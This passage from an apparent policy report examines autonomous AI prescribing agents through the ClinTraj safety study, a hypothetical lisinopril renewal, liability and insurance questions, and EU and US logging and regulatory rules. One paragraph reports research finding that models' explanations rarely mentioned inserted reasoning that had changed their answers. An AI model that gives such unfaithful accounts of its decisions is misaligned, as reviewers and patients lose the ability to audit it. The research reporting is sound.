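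The study used 300 cases: 96 cardiology admissions at a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from the US database MIMIC-IV, and 108 teaching cases from the public collection ASCENT. Seven AI systems worked through the Chinese cases. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two medical models, and two systems in which several AI "specialists" advise a lead AI. Four of the seven, which the researchers could run on their own computers, also worked through the other cases.

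An AI judge scored every decision. For the main results, ten people with clinical backgrounds scored a sample of 300 complete runs, containing 1,372 decisions. Three of the ten scored each decision independently, and senior physicians settled large disagreements. The percentages below refer to runs that ended in an acceptable final diagnosis.

| Source | At least one potentially unsafe decision on the way | At least one unacceptable decision on the way |
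|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% | 51.0% |
| ASCENT | 39.6% | 24.3% |

A correct diagnosis hid a potentially unsafe step in more than half of the Chinese cases (95% confidence interval 42.9% to 66.9%). GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs on the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those successful runs included a potentially unsafe decision. The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action. The risk was slightly higher at the last decision before discharge (29.0%) than at admission (23.0%).

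A run counts as failed if it contains even one bad decision, so longer cases have more chances to fail. The MIMIC-IV cases averaged 5.8 checkpoints and the ASCENT cases 2.7, which probably explains some of the difference between them. No patient received any of this advice. The researchers did not score the decisions of the clinicians who treated these patients, so the results cannot show whether the AI systems were safer or less safe than doctors.

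Across all sources, the AI judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinical raters. A hospital that relied on such a judge alone would greatly overestimate the number of unsafe decisions.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether feedback helps. They took 150 runs up to the first error and continued each one with different kinds of feedback. A model drafted the corrections, which stated the problem, the right action and the reason for it.

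| Feedback after the error | Error gone at the next checkpoint | New, unrelated unsafe problem within two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| "Not accepted; reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Correction with reasons | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Telling a system to reconsider worked no better than leaving it alone. Corrections with reasons fixed most errors, but new problems followed more often. A correction led to a defensible decision with no new unsafe problem within two checkpoints in only 39.6% of cases. Some systems seem to have kept following corrections that new results had made out of date. A clinician who rejects an agent's proposal should therefore explain why and also check the agent's next few proposals.

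ClinTraj also provides evidence that a replay should use only the data available at the time of each decision. In a separate run on the Chinese cases, the researchers gave the systems the complete record at every checkpoint and asked what they would do at that time. An AI judge found explicit reliance on results that did not yet exist in 51.2% of the decisions before the last checkpoint. The share of runs containing an unacceptable decision rose from 55.3% to 88.7% by the AI judge's strict count. The share with an acceptable final diagnosis hardly changed, so an auditor who checked only the diagnosis would have missed the increase in unacceptable decisions.

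A similar review of the lisinopril renewal would first have to define "available", because an agent chooses its own searches, whereas the researchers in ClinTraj give each system its evidence. The renewal looks reasonable given the data the agent retrieved in May, but much worse given everything in the clinic's system, including the receptionist's message. The reviewer should rate it both ways, first to assess the decision and then to assess the search.

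### Clinicians' explanations are also partly made afterwards

Doctors cannot guarantee that the reasons they give are the real ones, so it may seem unfair to demand this of software. A doctor usually writes her reasons after deciding. Berdahl and colleagues found that notes can be wrong about what a doctor did, so they can also be wrong about why she did it. People can sincerely give a sensible reason for a choice they made out of habit or haste. In the lisinopril case, the doctor might explain that she judged the cough to be trivial, when she had been watching the gauge and barely heard it.

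The usual reply is that a clinician can be questioned and held to a standard, and questioning does produce evidence that a note lacks. A reviewer can ask the clinician whether she saw the message about the cough, what would have made her switch drugs, and how she handles other patients with the same complaint, then check her answers against the audit log and her other prescriptions. But her memory fades, and by the time of the review she knows about the broken hip and has reason to defend herself. Questioning makes her account easier to test, but it is still not a direct report of what caused the decision.

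Questioning a language model is less useful. It has no memory of the renewal beyond the text someone gives it, so it composes a new explanation. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted reasoning into models' working text, which reliably changed the models' answers, and then asked the models about the change. Their explanations rarely mentioned the inserted reasoning, especially when it was blatantly wrong. However, if the clinic has kept the inputs and the version still runs, a reviewer can rerun the software's decision 50 times with one fact removed. That can't be done with a doctor, so a reviewer can learn some things about the software's decision that no interview could establish about a doctor's.

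The other half of the reply, the standard, separates doctors from software less than it first appears to. A reviewer doesn't need to know anyone's true reasons to judge whether a competent doctor with the same information would have renewed the drug. ClinTraj applies that kind of test to AI systems. Getting reviewers to agree is difficult, however. When all ten of Chen and colleagues' raters assessed the same 50 decisions, their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance, was only 0.16 on whether a decision could cause moderate or severe harm and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. The AI judge had already flagged all 50 as errors, and such scores tend to be low when the cases are so alike. Even so, the verdict on a renewal could depend heavily on who reviews it, whether a doctor or an agent made the decision.

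A doctor can also learn from the review, and will probably think of lisinopril the next time a patient mentions a dry cough. But an agent will treat the next patient as it treated this one unless someone changes its instructions, searches or model.

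## Responsibility and logging duties when no clinician decided

A doctor who signs an AI-written note is responsible for it because they had a chance to read it first. When an AI agent renews lisinopril under a clinic protocol that requires no approval, nobody has a chance to review the renewal before it is issued. A physician's name on the prescription shows whose licence was used, but it doesn't show that the physician assessed the request.

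US law has not settled who is responsible when no clinician made the decision. Malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI, and liability can extend to hospitals, but no federal statute assigns a share of responsibility to an AI system (AJMC, 2026). Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor on Utah's advisory group, considers it unclear whether an AI company takes on the responsibility that a signing doctor normally has. She said the courts have not decided, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet" (Marketplace, *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026).

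### Who could answer for the renewal

The company that makes the agent is the most obvious candidate. It chose the model and the checks, decides when to update them, and holds much of the evidence. If it has to pay for a harm, it has a reason to correct the fault for every later patient, which a single doctor cannot do. The American College of Radiology's *Who Is Responsible and Liable* argues that vendors will have to take on more of the risk once AI works autonomously. But the company may not control the cause of the harm. In the lisinopril case, it could point to the signed note, which another vendor's scribe had drafted, and to the clinic, which never connected the agent to its message folder. A start-up may also be unable to pay for many injuries.

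The clinic adopted the protocol, decided that routine renewals needed no approval, and knew that telephone messages were stored in a separate folder. It also has a relationship with the patient and, usually, insurance. But it cannot inspect the model, and a small practice cannot test each update. It seems fair to hold the clinic responsible for what it could decide, such as which drugs the agent renews and which parts of the record the agent searches. With a service such as Doctronic, the maker and the provider are the same company, so the patient does not have to work out which of them failed.

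Naming a physician gives the patient a licensed person to pursue under familiar malpractice law. Utah relies on this, and its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the named physician as the "prescriber of record" and as an accountable practitioner behind every order. HealthDay reports that each prescription in Nolla's acne pilot carries a clinician's name although no person writes it. But a physician who never saw the request could not have stopped it, and making her pay would not change how the software handles the next one. Utah has also agreed not to discipline a Doctronic physician who only lent her name, which leaves her accountability for such a renewal almost entirely to the civil courts. It is more reasonable to hold her responsible for a protocol she wrote, for example if it left out a question about cough.

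Some proposals would treat the software itself as licensed. KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told the Associated Press that Utah has in effect already given a medical licence to something that is not human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but wants standards as rigorous as those for doctors. One of the long-term models on the State of Utah's slides for the medical board is based on physician licensure. The FDA would evaluate the training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would handle continuing enforcement.

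A licence would bring an entry test, a supervised period and an authority that could suspend the system. It would not compensate anyone, and because software has no money or livelihood to lose, any claim would have to be made against whoever is responsible for the program. An update can also substantially change the program overnight, so the regulator would have to decide which updates need a new examination.

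On these arguments, the maker should be held responsible first. The clinic should be responsible for its own settings, and the physician for any protocol she approved. A licence could control who enters the market, but an insured company would have to back it.

### The insurance behind the eye test and Doctronic

Two companies have accepted this role, at least in public. IDx, which made the autonomous eye test, bought liability insurance to cover injuries to patients, according to Imaging Technology News. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, later welcomed American Medical Association policy that makes developers of autonomous AI responsible for managing liability (Digital Diagnostics' *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations*). Digital Diagnostics has a commercial interest in this position, since a clinic is more likely to buy a test if the maker pays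 for the test's mistakes.

An insurer can estimate the risk of the eye test fairly well, because the model is fixed and has been tested in a trial. The company's promise concerns the test's performance, so it might not help a patient whose clinic mixed up the photographs or never sent the referral. The policy's limits and exclusions do not appear to be public.

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Doctronic has a malpractice policy covering its AI system, which the company says holds the system to the same legal standard as a doctor. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that if patients have problems, "whether it's caused by the AI or not - we will take the risk". That promise is broader than liability insurance normally supports, because a liability policy pays what the company legally owes, and a court decides how much that is. If a court had upheld the damages cap that Doctronic's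 terms of service once contained, the insurer would have owed the patient no more than the capped amount.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that participants must insure against AI-related clinical risks or self-insure before enrolling any patients, but its signed agreement with Doctronic has no insurance clause. A later amendment may have added one, since the state's slides mention changes to Doctronic's terms "to clarify liability". The agreement does require Doctronic to indemnify the office and the licensing division against claims arising from Doctronic's work. Patients, however, have to rely on an insurance policy whose terms outsiders cannot check.

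A company that self-insures pays claims from its own funds, so the lisinopril patient could recover only what the company could afford. Many malpractice policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If Doctronic's policy is one of these and the company let it lapse after the pilot, a claim made a year later might not be covered unless the company had bought an extension.

### What a missing log does to a claim

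To win an ordinary negligence claim, the patient must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant's conduct fell below the required standard, and that this failure caused her injury. To prove causation for the lisinopril renewal, she must show that the failure led to the renewal and that the renewal led to her fall.

| What she must prove | Best evidence | Her position if the log is gone |
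|---|---|---|
| A duty of care | The prescription, the clinic's protocol or the service's terms | Little changed |
| Poor care | The searches the agent ran and the questions it asked | She cannot show that it skipped the message folder |
| The failure led to the renewal | The exact input and software version | Nobody can rerun the decision |
| The renewal led to the fall | Hospital records and a medical expert | Little changed |

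The defendant controls the evidence in the two middle rows, which are the parts of the claim that differ most from a case against a doctor.

A full log can let a court estimate the probability of causation. In the invented reruns with the cough in the input, the model renewed the drug in 46 of 50 runs when the note contained the scribe's reassuring sentence, and in 19 of 50 without it. If the sentence never made a renewal less likely, about 27 of the 46 renewals, or 59%, would not have happened without it. US civil courts generally ask whether a cause is more likely than not, so 59% would favour the patient. However, with only 50 runs per version of the note, the 95% range is roughly 41% to 71%. An expert would want several hundred runs, which is possible only if the inputs are on file and the old model version can still be run.

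A missing log can hurt an innocent company too, just as a deleted recording can hurt an innocent doctor.

### Shifting the burden of proof

Lawmakers can help the patient by requiring the defendant to disclose its evidence, or by having the court presume part of her case unless the defendant disproves it. German law has long used such a presumption for medical records. Under section 630h of the German Civil Code, if a provider failed to record an essential medical measure, or did not keep the record for the required time, the court presumes that the provider did not take the measure.

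The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but not that the maker was at fault. Under Article 9, once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes a defect under Article 10. It also presumes the defect, the causal link or both if proof remains excessively difficult because of technical complexity and she has shown that what she cannot prove is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. The directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

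The disclosure rule covers only evidence that the maker has at its disposal, so a patient cannot use it to obtain a log that the maker has lawfully deleted. She could still rely on the presumption for technically complex cases, but she would have to show a likely defect without the log, which is the best evidence of one.

The directive does not cover negligence claims against a clinic or doctor who only used the product. The European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, presume a breach of duty if the defendant refused, and in some cases presume that the breach caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so negligence claims still depend on each country's rules.

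Companies can object that such presumptions may make them pay for harm they did not cause, such as when a patient would have fainted anyway. They would also have a reason to store more patient data than they need. But a company with a good log can rebut a presumption at little cost. A reasonable compromise would apply the presumption only if the law required the defendant to keep the missing log, so it matters how long that duty lasts.

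The United States has no equivalent rule for AI. A plaintiff can demand relevant files, but only those that still exist. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell the jury to assume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable only if the party that lost it intended to deprive the other side of it. Routine deletion before anyone expected a lawsuit would not meet that test.

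### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to keep logs. The renewal agent would probably be high-risk, because software that decides on treatment usually counts as a medical device that an outside body must certify.

Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the product after sale and supervise its operation. For most systems, the Act does not list what each entry must contain. An agent's log could meet a narrow reading of Article 12 but omit the model's full input, which a reviewer of the lisinopril renewal would need.

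Article 19 requires the maker to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

| Record | Minimum retention |
|---|---|
| Logs of a high-risk AI system, EU | Six months |
| The maker's technical documentation, EU | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
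| Patient records, Germany | Ten years after treatment ends |
| Hospital patient records, France | Twenty years in general |
| Patient records, hospitals in the US Medicare programme | Five years |

A reviewer five years later could therefore find out how the maker designed the agent, but not what it did for a particular patient. Six months is only the minimum retention period, and there is a good argument that an "appropriate" period for an agent that renews long-term drugs is several years. But data protection law favors shorter retention, and a company that wants to delete early can cite the six-month figure.

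These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus amended the Act to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A system already on sale by then is generally exempt until its maker changes the design significantly. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices into the part of the Act where these articles would not apply directly. If lawmakers agree, the logging duty for a prescribing agent would depend on device law.

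### The FDA's position on AI prescribing

The FDA regulates some AI health software as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). It is still unclear whether that includes prescribing systems. In January 2026 the agency declined to comment on Utah's pilot and said the matter was outside its regulatory purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, thought the agency might defer to the states, as it has on medical marijuana, or step in later. Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

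In the same July report, an FDA spokesperson said that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. But a month earlier, UpDoc, a start-up based at Stanford Medicine, had announced FDA clearance for patient-facing software built on language models. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes the software as an agent that can adjust medication doses and reports that the clearance covers prescription management for type 2 diabetes. The FDA may not consider the software a chatbot, but the clearance still makes it harder to argue that medication decisions by AI fall outside the agency's remit.

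A discussion paper of 18 August 2026 goes further in that direction. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the paper would rate software by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of an error could be. Prescribing is one of the paper's examples of an "action-taking" function, which generally carries more risk than giving information, but the rating would vary with the treatment. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision. A lisinopril renewal without a clinician's approval would probably rank high for independence and moderate for consequences.

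The paper compares testing with the way doctors qualify, with benchmarks in place of board exams and a clinical trial period in place of supervised practice. It also suggests that clinicians could periodically review samples of real inputs and outputs, which would oblige companies to store at least some of them. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA separately asked whether agents need extra oversight because they act in several steps, use outside tools and leave people fewer chances to review. The paper creates no duties, and the FDA took comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026).

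If the FDA treats a prescribing system as a device, its existing reporting rules (21 CFR Part 803) apply. The manufacturer must report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, such as a broken hip. Hospitals have ten working days to report serious injuries to the manufacturer, and deaths to both the manufacturer and the FDA. Doctors' offices are exempt. The rules require manufacturers to keep files on the events they report, but not a log of every decision the system makes.

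### Bills on AI prescribing

The main federal bill, H.R. 238, would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs. Representative David Schweikert introduced it in January 2025, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to MobiHealthNews' *Proposed legislation paves the way for AI to prescribe drugs* (2025). The AI would need both authorisation under a state statute and approval, clearance or authorisation from the FDA. Utah's temporary waiver might not satisfy the state requirement, and Doctronic has announced no FDA clearance. The bill contains no rules on liability or logs. As of late November 2026, there was no sign that it had advanced, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

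Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. The Associated Press reported in July that many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that supports medical AI. Adam Meier, the institute's health policy director, attributes opposition mainly to doctors' economic fears. Alan Smith, who heads Utah's medical board, responds that patients' circumstances often change within six months, and that blood thinners on Doctronic's list can become dangerous if a patient develops an ulcer.

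Like Utah, Texas and Wyoming have chosen to waive rules for AI companies. Other states are adding limits. Oregon prohibits AI from using protected titles such as "nurse", and Illinois restricts its use in therapy without a licensed professional, according to AJMC.

### The lisinopril case under EU and US law

Suppose the agent goes on the market in Germany in January 2029, after the logging duties have taken effect in their present form. It renews the lisinopril on 10 May, and the patient falls on 20 October. The clinic and the maker are allowed to delete their logs on 10 November, three weeks after the fall, when she may still be recovering from surgery.

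| Whom she could ask | For what | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic | A copy of the agent's log | 10 November 2029, unless it keeps logs for longer |
| The clinic | Her medical record, with the March message if it forms part of it | At least ten years after treatment ends |
| The agent's maker | Its log, if it holds one | 10 November 2029, on the same condition |
| The agent's maker | Compensation for a defective product | Usually three years after she knew, or should have known, of the harm, the defect and the maker |
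| The clinic | Compensation for negligence | Normally the end of 2032, if she learned the cause in 2029 |

She could use her right of access under EU data protection law to request the log, and should ask in the same letter that nobody delete it. A surviving log would show that the side-effect check passed because of the note. If the log has been deleted, she still has the March message, and an expert could argue that a safe agent would have searched for it. The scribe's maker is another possible defendant, because its product left out the cough.

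Suppose Utah extends Doctronic's pilot and allows blood-pressure prescriptions to be reviewed after they go out instead of before. Doctronic renews the patient's lisinopril on 10 May 2027, and she falls on 20 October.

| Whom she could ask | For what | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | The interview and the log of its decision points | Unknown. The agreement sets no retention period |
| Doctronic or the named physician | Compensation for malpractice | Two years after she discovers, or should have discovered, the injury, and no later than 10 May 2031 |
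| Doctronic | Compensation for a defective product | Two years after she discovers, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause |
| The pharmacy | The prescription, with its AI label if the pharmacy kept it | As long as pharmacy rules require |
| The state | Doctronic's monthly reports, under public records law | As long as the state keeps them, subject to confidentiality exemptions |

A court hearing a claim against Doctronic would have to settle whether the company counts as a healthcare provider under Utah's malpractice statute or whether its software counts as a product, depending on the kind of claim. The named physician could respond that she never saw the request. The patient's lawyer would do best to write to Doctronic as soon as anyone suspects the drug caused harm, because the company would then have to preserve whatever records it still had.
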